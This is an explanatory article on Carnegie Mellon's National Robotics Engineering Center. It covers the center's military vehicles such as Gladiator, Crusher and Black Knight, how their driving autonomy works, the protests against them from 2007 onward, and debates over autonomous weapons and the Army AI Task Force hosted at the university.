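# Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center and the debate over military robots and autonomous weapons

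## What NREC is and what it has built for the military

The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) is a unit of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. It builds robots under contract for mining, farming and energy companies and for government agencies, including the US military. Two of its best-known military vehicles, Gladiator and Black Knight, were designed with machine guns, and activists and students have protested against this kind of work since at least 2007. NREC is separate from CMU's Software Engineering Institute, a much larger unit with its own defense funding, so readers can't infer much about one from figures for the other.

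Accounts differ slightly on when NREC was founded and with how much money. *Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center Unveils Futuristic Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles*, a Carnegie Mellon University press release from April 2006, dates the founding to 1994, with a $2.5 million NASA grant to bring mobile robots out of the laboratory by working directly with American industry. NREC itself gives 1996 and $5 million. The most detailed history, *Robots in the Backyard* (2021), which CMU commissioned from the consulting firm Fourth Economy, says that talks with NASA began in 1994 and the partnership formed in 1995. It describes the roboticists working from trailers while builders renovated an old foundry around them in the Lawrenceville neighborhood. NASA also promised matching money for projects with industry on top of the $2.5 million, which may account for the larger figure.

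Defense work came later, around 2000, and public money then dominated the budget for several years. In 2008 *Center Builds Robots With More Bang for the Buck*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, described NREC as "a hybrid between a university center and a contractor". The description fits the maturity of what NREC delivers. Engineers rate maturity on a nine-step scale that NASA devised, from a basic principle (1) to a system proven in use (9). Most university laboratories stay between 1 and 3, according to Fourth Economy, while NREC told AFCEA that its defense projects reach 5 or 6. That means a working prototype that has run in realistic conditions but is not ready to issue to troops. Somebody else has to turn it into a product. Caterpillar did so with NREC's self-driving system for mining trucks and had put it on more than 275 of them by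 2021. Most of the combat vehicles never became products.

As of August 2026, NREC reported having more than 150 robotics experts and having received more than $700 million in funding over its lifetime. The latest figure for its annual budget is "$30M+", from Carnegie Mellon University's *Associate Director of Business Development*, a 2024 advertisement for a job finding and closing commercial and defense projects. Herman Herman, who has worked at NREC since it opened, became its director in 2015.

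The military share of that budget is harder to determine because NREC does not publish it. Fourth Economy put the recent ratio of public to private money between 1:1 and 3:2, so government supplied 50 to 60 percent. The military share could be higher or lower than that, because some public money goes to civilian projects and some private clients, such as BAE Systems, are arms makers. In 2016, NREC was recovering from the loss of 40 researchers to the ride-hailing company Uber and had just won four federal contracts, according to Fontaine in *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'*. Three were for defense and made up about nine-tenths of the money. The fourth paid for robots that monitor sorghum plants.

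### Who drives and who fires

Who drives an uncrewed armed vehicle and who fires its weapon are separate questions. Under teleoperation, a person steers the vehicle or aims its gun from a distance through a data link. Driving autonomy is software that senses the terrain and picks a route with no human steering. Targeting autonomy is software that selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. A weapon that can do this to people once activated is a lethal autonomous weapon. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which means the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular attack.

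A machine can have autonomy in driving without autonomy in using weapons, or the reverse. A vehicle may cross ten miles of forest by itself and still need a soldier to fire its weapon, and a gun bolted to a wall could in principle choose its own targets. Most of what NREC has published about autonomy concerns driving.

### Two robots for the Marines

NREC designed Gladiator, a six-wheeled vehicle weighing about a ton, for the Marine Corps. The work began in 2002 with money from the Office of Naval Research, and the team demonstrated a prototype's mobility in February 2004 and its scouting in July, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Gladiator*. In February 2005 the Pentagon's joint office for ground robots awarded CMU $26.4 million to finish the design and build six vehicles for the Marines to evaluate. CMU beat Lockheed Martin for the contract, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's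 *CMU building armored robot for U.S. Marines* reported, and CMU's industrial partner, United Defense (soon part of BAE Systems), hoped to build as many as 200 of the vehicles at a plant south of Pittsburgh.

Weapons were part of the plan for Gladiator from early on. In June 2003, Marines in Hawaii demonstrated an early version that carried a medium machine gun and rockets. NREC's *Infantry Support*, a description of the vehicle, lists "direct fire" among its missions, along with reconnaissance and the detection of chemical agents, and specifies mounts for two models of machine gun and a shoulder-launched assault weapon. The operator wore a helmet-mounted screen and held a controller like a game console's, and the whole kit fit in a backpack. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon, BAE Systems Hold First Public Demonstration of Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, a release from August 2005,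 called Gladiator "tele-operated, semi-autonomous". The automatic function that the project's lead scientist described to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette was avoiding obstacles such as craters while driving.

The Office of Naval Research expected Gladiator to become the first combat vehicle of its type that the Department of Defense fielded, but there is no sign that this happened. NREC writes that it "designed, developed, field tested and successfully demonstrated" the machine, and claims no deployment. Some years later, Defense Media Network's *Marine Corps Unmanned Systems* reported that robotic Humvees were too large and too noisy, and that the Marines were still weighing what sort of robot could accompany small units over rough ground. NREC had designed Gladiator for more or less that job. It is unclear whether the Corps formally cancelled the program or let it lapse.

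Dragon Runner, the other Marine robot of those years, is the only machine described here with a clear record of service in a war zone. It is a remote-controlled, four-wheeled scout of about 20 pounds that a Marine can throw. A CMU spin-off company, Automatika, built twelve prototypes, which reached the Marines in 2004. The defense firm QinetiQ bought Automatika in 2007, and by about 2010 hundreds of production models had gone to bomb-disposal teams, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Dragon Runner*. Hagen Schempf, who led the development, said one use was scouting ahead of troops in the streets of Fallujah, Iraq. That article credits the Robotics Institute as a whole, while Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Dragon Runner* names NREC and Automatika as joint developers. Neither source mentions a weapon.

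### Spinner and Crusher

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, wanted a much bigger vehicle. Boeing (2002) announced in July that it and CMU had won $5.5 million to build and test a prototype "unmanned ground combat vehicle" with hybrid power. NREC's vehicle under that program was Spinner. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Crusher*, it was the first cross-country robot vehicle of more than six tons designed from the ground up. Its successor, Crusher, weighs 6.5 tons and is 29 percent lighter, which implies that Spinner weighed about nine tons.

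NREC unveiled two Crushers in April 2006. With no crew, the vehicles needed no seats, cockpit or armor to protect people, and each could carry more than 8,000 pounds of payload and armor at up to 26 miles per hour. A diesel generator charged the batteries, and a separate electric motor drove each of the six wheels. Carnegie Mellon University said DARPA and the Army had spent $35 million by then. Scientific American's *A New Robot Rolls, and a New Prize Is Set* gave $24 million for a five-year project, but the two figures may not cover the same things.

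The release described no gun on Crusher, despite the words "combat vehicle". The vehicle had a mast for surveillance cameras, and John Bares, then NREC's director, predicted that such vehicles would serve in convoys and support before moving into "tactical roles". Bares also said that Crusher was "not being designed for production", and it remained a test bed.

At the unveiling, a human operator drove both vehicles by remote control over a course of rubble and logs behind the building. The program's main purpose was to develop software that would replace the operator. The sensors were to be added that summer, followed by field trials in Washington State and Texas.

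### How the driving software works

Driving autonomy of this kind runs as a loop that starts with the vehicle measuring the ground. NREC's clearest public description of this step is for a sister vehicle, the *Black Knight*, whose perception system combines camera images with distances from a laser scanner, which times pulses of light as they bounce back. Together they reveal "positive" obstacles that stick up, such as boulders, and "negative" ones, such as ditches, which are harder to see because there is nothing there to reflect the light.

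Software then turns the measurements into a cost map, a grid of the terrain in which each cell has a number for how risky it is to cross. Smooth dirt gets a low number, thick brush gets a higher one, and a cliff edge counts as impassable.

Next, a planner searches for the lowest-cost route to the goal. A route's cost is roughly the sum, over its cells, of the cost per meter times the meters traveled. In a hypothetical case, the straight line crosses 50 meters of brush at a cost of 4 per meter, for a total of 200, while a detour follows 90 meters of dirt track at a cost of 1 per meter, for a total of 90, so the vehicle takes the detour. Finally, controllers convert the route into motor commands, the vehicle moves a little, the sensors take new readings and the process repeats. A good planner also keeps a large map in memory, so that a vehicle in a dead end can back out and try elsewhere. Tony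 Stentz, later NREC's director, and a student developed a planner of this type, Field D*, with Army Research Laboratory sponsorship, and NASA's Mars rovers also used it.

The weak point is the cost map, because a laser can detect that something is knee-high, but grass and rock can both be that height. *Robots in the Backyard* and the press releases contain no distances or failure rates for Crusher's own trials, and Army Guide's *NREC Receives $14.4 Million to Develop and Demonstrate Next-Generation Autonomous Ground Vehicle* includes only the phrase "unparalleled toughness and mobility". A later experiment on a different off-road vehicle shows more clearly what the map does. *How Does It Feel?* (2022) compared a baseline that marked only dangerously tall objects with a system that also learned the costs of different surfaces. Given a choice between smooth concrete and grass, the baseline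 immediately turned and drove straight for the goal over the grass, because it could not tell the two surfaces apart. On a course with a dirt path beside a patch of grass, which the researchers ran five times for each learned map, the robot took the dirt path in most runs. They then tested on longer trails, one of 400 meters with tight turns and one of 3,150 meters over hills, gravel and large pebbles. The short tests are small samples, with only one baseline run in the concrete-and-grass trial, but they isolate the effect of the costs and show that changing them changes the route.

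A cost map represents a person in the way as an obstacle to steer around. Autonomous targeting would need software beyond the cost map and planner to recognize people or vehicles as targets, aim at them and release the weapon, though some sensors could serve both navigation and targeting.

### Black Knight

Black Knight, a 12-ton BAE Systems prototype that looks like a small tank, combined a gun turret with autonomous driving. BAE hired NREC in 2006 for the sensing, remote control and navigation. The turret, derived from the one on the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, held a 30-millimeter gun and a machine gun, according to Defense Update's *Black Knight*.

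Soldiers could operate the Black Knight from inside a Bradley or on foot. *Remote Operation of the Black Knight Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle*, by NREC engineers Valois, Herman and colleagues (2008), lists three ways to control its movement: path tracking, fully autonomous movement and "guarded teleoperation". In guarded teleoperation, a soldier drives while the software marks obstacles on the display and stops the vehicle before anything it classes as lethal to the vehicle. The turret also had some limited automation, which is relevant to how its weapons were to be fired.

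The Army used Black Knight in operational tests so that soldiers could work out tactics for a large robot among crewed vehicles, but it did not adopt the vehicle. Much of this work was meant for Future Combat Systems, an Army modernization program. SlashGear's *This Futuristic Unmanned Tank Could Be A Game Changer* reports that the program ended in 2009 after the Army had spent $32 billion on it. BAE and NREC kept refining the vehicle and showed a new version in 2018.

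### From Crusher's successor to 2026

Crusher's successor was the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, a nine-ton vehicle that can reach 80 kilometers per hour. The Army paid $14.4 million for it. Like Crusher, it was a demonstrator, and NREC presents its suspension and hybrid drive as groundwork for later vehicles. DARPA then returned to off-road driving with the RACER program (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). NREC's *News Stories* lists a team from CMU and the University of Rochester as one of three in the program's first phase. RACER is a driving program, and NREC's notice mentions no weapon.

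The Army has since moved the same way, cancelling its plans to buy robotic combat vehicles and looking instead for driving software that would work on many platforms, according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*. It chose three startups for the work, in a field that university laboratories once had largely to themselves.

Much of NREC's other defense work since 2010 does not involve shooting. The center built a laser system that strips paint from Air Force planes, and it worked with the truck maker Oshkosh Defense on self-driving supply vehicles. Carnegie Mellon University's *NREC at 25* (2021) lists the vehicle project among the center's main achievements. Spice's *Keeping Fighters Safe* (2016) describes a demonstration for the Army in which an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter carried an NREC ground robot to survey a site that might be contaminated.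 The Navy's research office has more recently chosen NREC for an experiment in clearing explosives over large areas. In 2019, the Army placed its Artificial Intelligence Task Force at NREC under a contract worth up to $70 million over five years. That money could fund many kinds of project, and the total does not show how much, if any, went toward weapons.

The newest machine is Sabercat, an autonomous ground vehicle that NREC developed and CMU displayed at an Army robotics forum in June 2026. Carnegie Mellon's *Carnegie Foundry, Carnegie Mellon and American Drone Manufacturers Launch Initiative*, which also announced that NREC would help speed up drone production, identifies Sabercat only in a photo caption. The caption mentions no weapon or payload, so it is unclear what the Army might mount on the vehicle.

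## The case made by activists and students

Protests against military research at CMU began before NREC existed. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that Vincent Eirene, a Pittsburgh activist, had led demonstrations against the Software Engineering Institute since the mid-1980s. In January 2003, two months before the United States invaded Iraq, thousands of people gathered outside the institute, according to David Meieran, then a graduate student in philosophy at CMU. Meieran decided at that protest to leave the university and campaign against the war.

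By late 2004, Meieran and the Pittsburgh Organizing Group (POG), a local anti-war group, had also turned to robots. In Democracy Now!'s *Carnegie Military University* (2004), a broadcast interview named after the activists' nickname for CMU, he described Gladiator, with its machine gun and tear-gas launcher, and demanded that the university disclose the full extent of its military ties. He said people at CMU often didn't know who was paying for their work, and that a student could volunteer for a psychology study or take a programming job without learning that the military had funded it.

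### The blockade of March 2007

POG's campaign had mostly targeted recruiting stations before the group chose NREC. Its public call, *Barricade the War Machine in Pittsburgh* (2007), described Gladiator as "a remote controlled robo-tank designed for urban warfare", so the organizers objected to the machine knowing that a person operated it. Alex Bradley, an organizer, told Pittsburgh City Paper that protesters used to go to the place that made the bullets, and that NREC was "the modern equivalent of the bullet factory".

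On March 2 the protesters closed off both ends of the building in about five minutes, and they were in place when the first campus police officer arrived at 5:12 a.m. Fourteen people lay across the street at the back gate. They had chained themselves together at the wrist inside plastic pipes, which they had coated with tar, chicken wire and tape to make cutting difficult. At the front, six more blocked the gates, and another hung in a harness some 20 feet up a metal tripod. Participants came from the Pittsburgh area and from as far away as Chicago and Baltimore, and about 50 marchers joined them later that morning. Police cut the last person at the back free at 10:10 and arrested all 14 there. The group at the front unlocked themselves at noon. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that a few cars approached and turned around, and that the building looked largely empty all day.

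POG said it wanted to bring an anti-war message to a site that had "thus far received no public scrutiny". The claim was slightly too strong, given Meieran's interview, but the building was obscure. Mary Ruth Aull, a retired home-care nurse who shouted slogans through a bullhorn that morning, had worked in the area without knowing that NREC was there. Bradley had conceded in advance that the blockade would not end the war.

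On May 3, 2007, prosecutors dropped all charges against 13 protesters in exchange for 25 hours of community service each, and the judge, Gene Ricciardi, called their protest a "courageous decision", according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Robotics center protesters deal for community service*. The fourteenth person arrested may have been the group's one minor, whose case would normally go to juvenile court. The defense lawyer, Mike Healey, said that pressure from unnamed federal agencies had blocked an earlier deal in March. The district attorney's office did not comment.

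POG also claimed that NREC got most of its funding from the Pentagon. City Paper found Pentagon sponsors for nine of the 21 projects on NREC's website. The others included a golf-course mower for Toro and an orchard sprayer for John Deere. This count doesn't show what share of the funding came from the Pentagon, since one combat vehicle may cost more than several mowers. Meieran thought the civilian projects were irrelevant because they "sanitized" the consequences of the military ones.

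The group returned to NREC's work in January 2008, when 15 people walked almost two miles through the suburbs in freezing weather to picket the home of NREC's director, John Bares. Pittsburgh City Paper's *House Call* says they were protesting a $14 million contract to develop Crusher further, as part of "a new generation of unmanned offensive ground weapons". This was probably the Army's award for a demonstrator to succeed Crusher. If so, POG overstated what the Army was buying.

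### The student campaigns

In 2007, students Kristen Lukiewski and Kelly Cahill also criticized Gladiator in an editorial for The Tartan, the campus newspaper, titled "Killer Robots Pose Moral and Branding Issues for University". They expected Gladiator to destroy lives, and urged CMU to "redirect our learning and research towards things that will enhance lives instead". The mention of branding in the title suggests they also had a more practical worry about the university's reputation. Their "killer robot" was a remote-controlled vehicle, but philosophers were starting to use the same phrase for weapons that choose their own targets, and the two meanings have been easy to confuse ever since.

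Ten years later, Calvin Pollak, a doctoral student in rhetoric, quoted that editorial with approval in *Killer Robots Cast Long Shadows Over Academe* (2017). Pollak named Gladiator, Black Knight, and a Navy-funded project at the Robotics Institute on surveillance by fleets of drones. The essay also attacked CMU's job fairs, where arms makers and intelligence agencies recruit students. Pollak expected the essay to make life as a student and instructor at CMU harder.

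Pollak was by then a leading voice in Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a campus group that formed shortly after Donald Trump's election in 2016 and took its name from the student movement of the 1960s. In April 2018, two SDS representatives met Gary Fedder, the vice provost for research, to ask for more openness about military work. As they understood Fedder, the research office checks that classified work happens only where the rules allow it, and does not judge whether the research is moral. CMU bans classified research except in its "semi-autonomous units", and PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, lists NREC among them. Fedder did not answer the site's questions, so this account of the meeting comes only from the students. Pollak concluded that the students would have to change CMU's research culture.

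That September, about ten SDS members handed out flyers at a campus event where Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics were recruiting, and early in 2019 the group criticized the Army's new artificial intelligence task force in The Tartan, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Some students, faculty remain uneasy about CMU's Army AI Task Force* (2019). The task force was based at NREC, but the students mainly objected that the university had consulted nobody before agreeing to it.

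After that, the protests focused even less on robots. In November 2019, students urged CMU to bar Palantir, a data-analysis company, from campus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used Palantir's software in a raid on Mississippi workplaces that led to nearly 700 arrests, according to WITF (2019). Two campaigns, one against ICE and one against predictive policing, then formed Against Carceral Tech. The group marched against facial recognition in September 2022. PublicSource reported that CMU had drafted a policy that would let it use the technology in criminal investigations, but shelved the draft after objections.

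Against Carceral Tech helped organize a rally in February 2024, during the war in Gaza, at which dozens of activists denounced "the CMU-to-war-machine pipeline". One of the organizing groups wanted the university to cut all ties with the US military and its contractors. Against Carceral Tech urged students to refuse work on military projects and demanded that CMU stop defense contractors from recruiting and speaking on campus. Darya Kharabi, a CMU graduate and organizer, told PublicSource that the group chose this demand because the university controls whom it invites, even if it may not control where its research money comes from.

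The 2024 coverage discusses the Software Engineering Institute and CMU's cybersecurity institute, but neither it nor reports on later protests name NREC. In 2025, 31 faculty and staff signed a letter opposing CMU's hosting of a summit with President Trump, according to TribLive. Wolf's *Carnegie Mellon Sees New Levels of Student Activism Amidst “ICE Out” Movement* describes around 100 students chanting against immigration raids. In June and July 2026, activists painted pro-Palestinian messages on the Fence, which CMU sets aside for students to paint. CMU opened investigations into ten of them and barred eight from campus, according to *Carnegie Mellon Punishing 10 Pro-Palestinian Activists for Free Expression* (2026) by Palestine Legal, which represents them. One of the students spoke of CMU's "complicity" in violence in Gaza, but the statement does not mention robots. That July, CMU publicized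 NREC's part in the new drone-manufacturing initiative.

Armed robots still draw attention, so a general loss of interest doesn't explain NREC's absence from these protests. At the University of Pennsylvania, the student magazine 34th Street (2026) linked a campus robotics lab to Ghost Robotics, which showed a robot dog with a sniper rifle in 2021. In Geneva, countries agreed in November to two more years of talks on autonomous weapons but to no firm rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A likelier explanation is that NREC has publicized nothing lately as vivid as Gladiator, which in 2007 gave protesters a picture of a gun on wheels with CMU's name attached.

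### War without casualties

The critics' main arguments apply to remote-controlled robots as well as to machines that pick their own targets, and their argument about money applies to military research of any kind.

The most important one concerns what Meieran called "sanitized warfare".

Voters in a democracy resist wars largely because their sons and daughters may die in them. Robots take some soldiers out of danger, so a government faces less resistance and fights more often. Meieran told Democracy Now! that robots would let the government kill civilians abroad "without affecting the troops here at home". Geoff Hollinger, a doctoral student at the Robotics Institute in 2007, shared the worry although he worked in the field. If robots do the fighting, he told City Paper, "you might see the country going to war more willy-nilly".

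The usual reply, made by CMU after the blockade and by a self-described war veteran in the comments under City Paper's preview, is that robots save soldiers' lives. Critics can accept this completely, because they argue that saving soldiers' lives leads to more wars. If robots halved the number of American soldiers who die in each war, American deaths would fall overall unless the country fought more than twice as many wars. But the halving would not protect people in the countries it attacks, so any additional war would mean more deaths among them.

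Hollinger also said that remote control "takes the soldier out of the heat of battle", and a calmer operator may make more rational decisions and spare some civilians. He found some military uses compelling, such as clearing mines. His two views are compatible, because wars could become more common even if each one became less brutal.

Neither Hollinger nor Meieran offered evidence that robots had made any government more willing to fight, and there could be none from Gladiator, which apparently never entered service. The United States invaded Iraq with a large human army, so the prospect of casualties doesn't always prevent a war, though it may shorten one. The argument also applies to body armor, long-range missiles and self-driving supply trucks, which all reduce a country's own losses. And some of the wars made easier to start might be worth fighting, for example to stop a massacre. In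 *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, Arandjelović goes further and argues that military AI may be good for peace in the long run, while acknowledging that nearly everyone else who writes on the subject is afraid of it. The lower-threshold argument seems plausible to the extent that casualties restrain governments, but nobody in the Pittsburgh debate measured how much they do.

### Retaliation against civilians

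Meieran also predicted that robots would make Americans less safe, because enemies who could not reach American soldiers would still want to retaliate against the United States. "They can't fight the U.S. war machine, but they can go after civilians", he told City Paper. CMU's spokesperson, Teresa Thomas, would not address the idea.

Of the critics' arguments about war, the prediction that robots will provoke attacks on civilians has the weakest connection to what NREC built. It depends on soldiers being almost entirely out of reach, but Gladiator's operator worked alongside Marine infantry. Even the Army's goal at the time, to have a third of its ground vehicles uncrewed by 2015, would have left crews in the other two-thirds. The prediction fits long-range drones better, because their operators can sit on another continent. But attacks on civilians long predate robots and have many other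 causes, so even with drones it would be hard to tell how many were provoked by robots.

### Military robots and the police

Meieran's "nightmare scenario" was that Dragon Runner and Gladiator would end up patrolling American streets, as other military equipment had passed to local police. He cited as a precedent the case of Victoria Snelgrove, a student whom a Boston police officer killed with a pepper-ball launcher in 2004, during celebrations of a Red Sox victory. Boston police had bought the launcher to use against protesters at that year's Democratic convention, he said. He argued that officers use such weapons sooner because they think of them as less lethal, and so end up using more force. A remote-controlled robot with tear gas might have the same effect.

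Thomas replied to the blockade that robotics has much broader uses outside the military, which partly supports Meieran. If the technology moves easily into surgery and cars, it can move into policing as well. Some police uses would be welcome, such as sending a robot toward a bomb. Little evidence supports Meieran's prediction about these two machines, however, and City Paper gives no example of a police force using either one. The later campus disputes over Palantir and facial recognition concern surveillance software, which is cheaper to distribute than a one-ton vehicle. Those disputes support the general concern about policing but do not show that NREC's robots contributed to it.

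### Distance and responsibility

Pollak objected on moral grounds, writing that projects like Black Knight let officials and citizens "dissociate themselves" from the death and destruction of war and so make a mass peace movement harder to build. The comparison of Black Knight's controls to a game controller illustrates this detachment.

Hollinger argues that a soldier at the controls may judge better when nobody is shooting at him. This only partly answers Pollak's concern that the public may stop paying attention, because voters could be indifferent to a war even if its operators were careful. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) take Hollinger's argument further in *Robots in War*, counting a robot's lack of emotions among its advantages on the battlefield. That advantage applies most fully to a machine that makes decisions itself, because a remote operator still has emotions.

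Autonomous weapons raise a separate problem, which Sparrow set out in *Killer Robots* (2007), published in the year of the blockade. If such a weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime, Sparrow argues, nobody can fairly be blamed, because its designers could not foresee every choice it would make, the commander did not make the choice, and punishing a machine makes little sense. Sparrow concludes that using it would be wrong. One possible reply is that commanders should answer for any weapon they release without being able to predict it. Sparrow counts torpedoes and cruise missiles among existing autonomous weapons, and an officer who launches one is still responsible for where it lands. Either way, the problem doesn't arise in the same form for a gun that a Marine fires by remote control, because there is a person to hold to account, even if the Marine is mistaken or badly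 informed.

### Money, training and jobs

The last argument is about the university more than its robots. Meieran said that military funding "becomes the norm" and that students learn the skills military contractors want, then go to work for them. He had seen this himself when a philosophy professor he worked with invited him to join a project to detect terrorist cells. Cella Sum, a CMU doctoral student who organizes with Against Carceral Tech, told PublicSource about joining a defense contractor after college, believing the work would do good. Sum quit after helping to develop a game that simulated battles in the Middle East.

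CMU spent nearly $200 million of Department of Defense money on research in its 2022 fiscal year, about 43 percent of its research spending. But PublicSource found that the largest awards go to the Software Engineering Institute, so the total is a poor measure of what a typical student encounters. Emelia Probasco, a veteran and researcher at Georgetown University, says defense money for universities is often "far removed" from weapons and pays for health care research and cybersecurity. Michael Klare, a professor emeritus of peace studies at Hampshire College, is more concerned with the work the same researchers might otherwise do on climate change or poverty.

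In CMU's own survey, less than 1 percent of employed students who graduated between 2020 and 2023 took a first job in the defense industry. The figure leaves out later jobs and may leave out technology companies that do some military work, but it is evidence against the critics' claim that large numbers of students go straight to arms makers.

The claim that faculty are under pressure to take military money is better supported. Illah Nourbakhsh, a CMU roboticist whose lab refuses such money, says that many colleagues can't afford to do the same because they must raise their own research funds. Others, he says, see defense work as a patriotic duty. Nourbakhsh still opposes university rules on defense funding, because other research can do harm too. He has taught a class on ethics in technology for 30 years so that students can decide for themselves which projects and jobs to refuse.

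## What Carnegie Mellon says about defense research

CMU has mostly answered its critics in short statements from spokespeople. In 2018 it declined several requests to interview its administrators for PublicSource's *Whose drone is this?*, an article about military research on campus. In 2006 and 2007 the university played down its part in military robots, but by 2026 it was advertising its service to national security.

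A CMU spokeswoman reportedly said in 2006 that the university had worked only on Crusher's machinery. This is hard to reconcile with the university's release unveiling the vehicle that April. Subcontractors did much of the mechanical work. An Irish company developed the suspension, a Pennsylvania firm designed the hull, and a battery maker built the battery. NREC developed the driving software, and the project also covered "payload integration", or fitting equipment to the vehicle.

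That equipment included a Rafael Mini-Typhoon gun mount holding a simulated .50-caliber weapon, according to DefenseTech's *Darpa's Smart, Mean, Off-Road Drone* (2006), published on the day of the unveiling. The spokeswoman may have meant that NREC built Crusher and somebody else supplied the gun, which is probably true, since Rafael is an arms maker. But engineers don't put a gun mount on a prototype unless someone expects the vehicle to carry weapons.

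After the blockade of March 2007, spokesperson Teresa Thomas wrote to Pittsburgh City Paper that robots were already helping surgeons and making cars safer. As a military example, Thomas cited robotic supply trucks, which would spare drivers the risk of mines and ambushes. City Paper counted nine Pentagon-sponsored projects among the 21 that NREC listed, which fits the claim that the military was one customer among several. The trucks would protect drivers without shooting at anyone, but NREC's website also listed the armed Gladiator, which was supposed to protect Marines partly by shooting, and simulation software to work out which targets a force could see and which threats could see it.

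### "Weapons research"

In February 2024, spokesperson Peter Kerwin told PublicSource that CMU does not conduct weapons research and works with the Department of Defense on health care, engineering and cybersecurity. Some of the awards PublicSource examined fit this description, such as $8.6 million for a portable artificial lung and $5.4 million for autonomous trauma care on the battlefield. Another, worth more than $13 million, paid for research on threat-recognition tools that could increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability".

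Whether Kerwin was right depends on what counts as weapons research. If the term covers only guns, missiles and explosives, NREC's known projects don't contradict him, because NREC built vehicles and other organizations supplied the guns. If it includes designing a machine to carry a weapon, Gladiator was weapons research. Under the $26.4 million contract of 2005, Carnegie Mellon and BAE Systems were to "design, develop and produce" the vehicles, with Carnegie Mellon responsible for the robotics and the overall design. Most people would say the designer of a fighter jet works on weapons, even if another company makes the missiles.

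Kerwin could reply that he was speaking in the present tense, and Gladiator's contract was 19 years old by then. That is reasonable, since there is no public evidence that NREC was designing an armed vehicle in 2024. It would be less convincing to say that Gladiator was product development and not research, because Carnegie Mellon's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) counts development as research.

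Software that finds targets is harder to classify because it doesn't fire weapons itself but can help determine where someone else fires. The Army brought this kind of work to NREC in 2019.

### The Army's AI Task Force

The Army launched its Artificial Intelligence Task Force at NREC on February 1, 2019. CMU's president, Farnam Jahanian, appeared with Army Secretary Mark Esper and General John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, which oversees the Army's modernization. The small unit had five officers and two other Army employees at NREC, according to the Army news article *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* (Sheftick, 2019). Five CMU staff worked with them to bring in other universities and companies.

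In *How CMU is preparing for the battleground of the future* (Mericle, 2019), Jahanian said that CMU had an obligation to use its talents for national defense. He spoke of tools that would take soldiers "out of harm's way" and save billions of dollars in maintenance. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, he also said that CMU's sponsored research for the Department of Defense was unclassified, in the public domain and useful to civilians as well. Michael McQuade, the vice president for research, said more cautiously that he expected the "initial" projects to be non-classified. He said the immediate focus was on predicting when equipment needs maintenance and on automating logistics. *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2019) also listed disaster relief and "situational awareness" among the priorities.

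Within months, the task force was developing target recognition software to identify military vehicles in images. According to Sheftick, this was one of its first projects and moved quickly because NREC teams had already put suitable cameras and laser scanners on robots. That September, *CMU quietly hosts Project Maven offshoot through Army AI Task Force* (Tunnard, 2019) described what was probably the same project, which aimed to find "targets and objects of interest" in footage from drones and other sensors. The project had ties to Project Maven, the Pentagon program for analyzing such footage with AI, which Google had decided to leave in 2018 after about 4,000 of its employees protested. Colonel Doug Matty, the task force's deputy director, connected the work to the Army's plans for long-range artillery and missiles. The software would advise commanders and leave the decisions to them.

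None of this contradicts Jahanian's statement that the work was unclassified, and "situational awareness" is vague enough to cover drone footage. But McQuade's emphasis on maintenance and logistics was misleading, even though the task force also worked on helicopter maintenance. Murray had been franker at the launch, when he told reporters that facial recognition could help the Army select targets when enemy fighters wear ordinary clothes (Linder, 2019, *To prepare for the future battlefield*).

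Reporters asked Jahanian whether CMU had set up an ethics committee before agreeing to the partnership. He didn't answer directly but said having the task force in Pittsburgh would let the university discuss the ethics of AI. In March 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, which was drafting AI ethics principles for the Pentagon, held meetings and a public listening session at CMU. Colonel David Barnes, who teaches philosophy at West Point, spent part of a sabbatical with the task force studying ethical questions. Matty told The Washington Times (2019) that ethics had to be considered at every stage from concept to fielding.

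David Danks, who then headed CMU's philosophy department, co-hosted the board's visit and made the best case for taking part. In *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military* (Maderer, 2019), an interview with CMU's press office, he argued that researchers can't influence how the military uses AI from "the sidelines". He admitted that involvement risked making CMU "complicit in bad outcomes", and wanted it to come with oversight. He worried less about killer robots than about a person bombing a hospital because software misclassified it. The task force was developing software of roughly that type, so the discussion was at least about the right problem. But a discussion can't stop a project the way an ethics committee with the power to refuse it could, and none of these accounts describes a project that CMU or the Army changed or dropped on ethical grounds.

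The local news site NEXTpittsburgh reported that Jahanian, Esper and Murray also declined to endorse a full ban on autonomous weapons. Esper doubted that a treaty would work, because many countries would build the weapons anyway. He and Murray said that the task force would need many more ethical discussions before it took on work of that kind. Declining to support a treaty does not mean they planned to build the weapons, and a university president standing beside the Army secretary was unlikely to break with government policy. Jahanian could still have promised that CMU would not develop them.

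Students and faculty objected to the partnership and to how CMU had agreed to it. Wilson Ekern, a sophomore in Students for a Democratic Society, said that when he applied, CMU didn't tell him it was "also a great war school". Georgia Crowther, a graduate student at the Robotics Institute, urged roboticists to see themselves as conscientious objectors and pointed out that NREC had plenty of humanitarian projects they could work on.

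Robert Strauss, a professor of economics and public policy who had been at CMU since 1979, told the Post-Gazette that classified defense research was not part of the university's culture in his early years there, and that some faculty spoke out against it. He saw the new partnership as a sign that "the line has blurred now" and that faculty had less and less say in running the university. But CMU had formally allowed classified work in some units for 30 years, so the line had blurred long before the partnership. His complaint about governance is stronger, because the administration had not consulted faculty or students before the launch and, according to Tunnard, gave no notice of the Maven project either.

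### The rule on classified research

The 1988 policy bars "restricted research" from most of the university. The term covers all classified research, plus any project that requires delaying publication by more than six months. The policy exempts "semi-autonomous units", which must have no association with an academic department.

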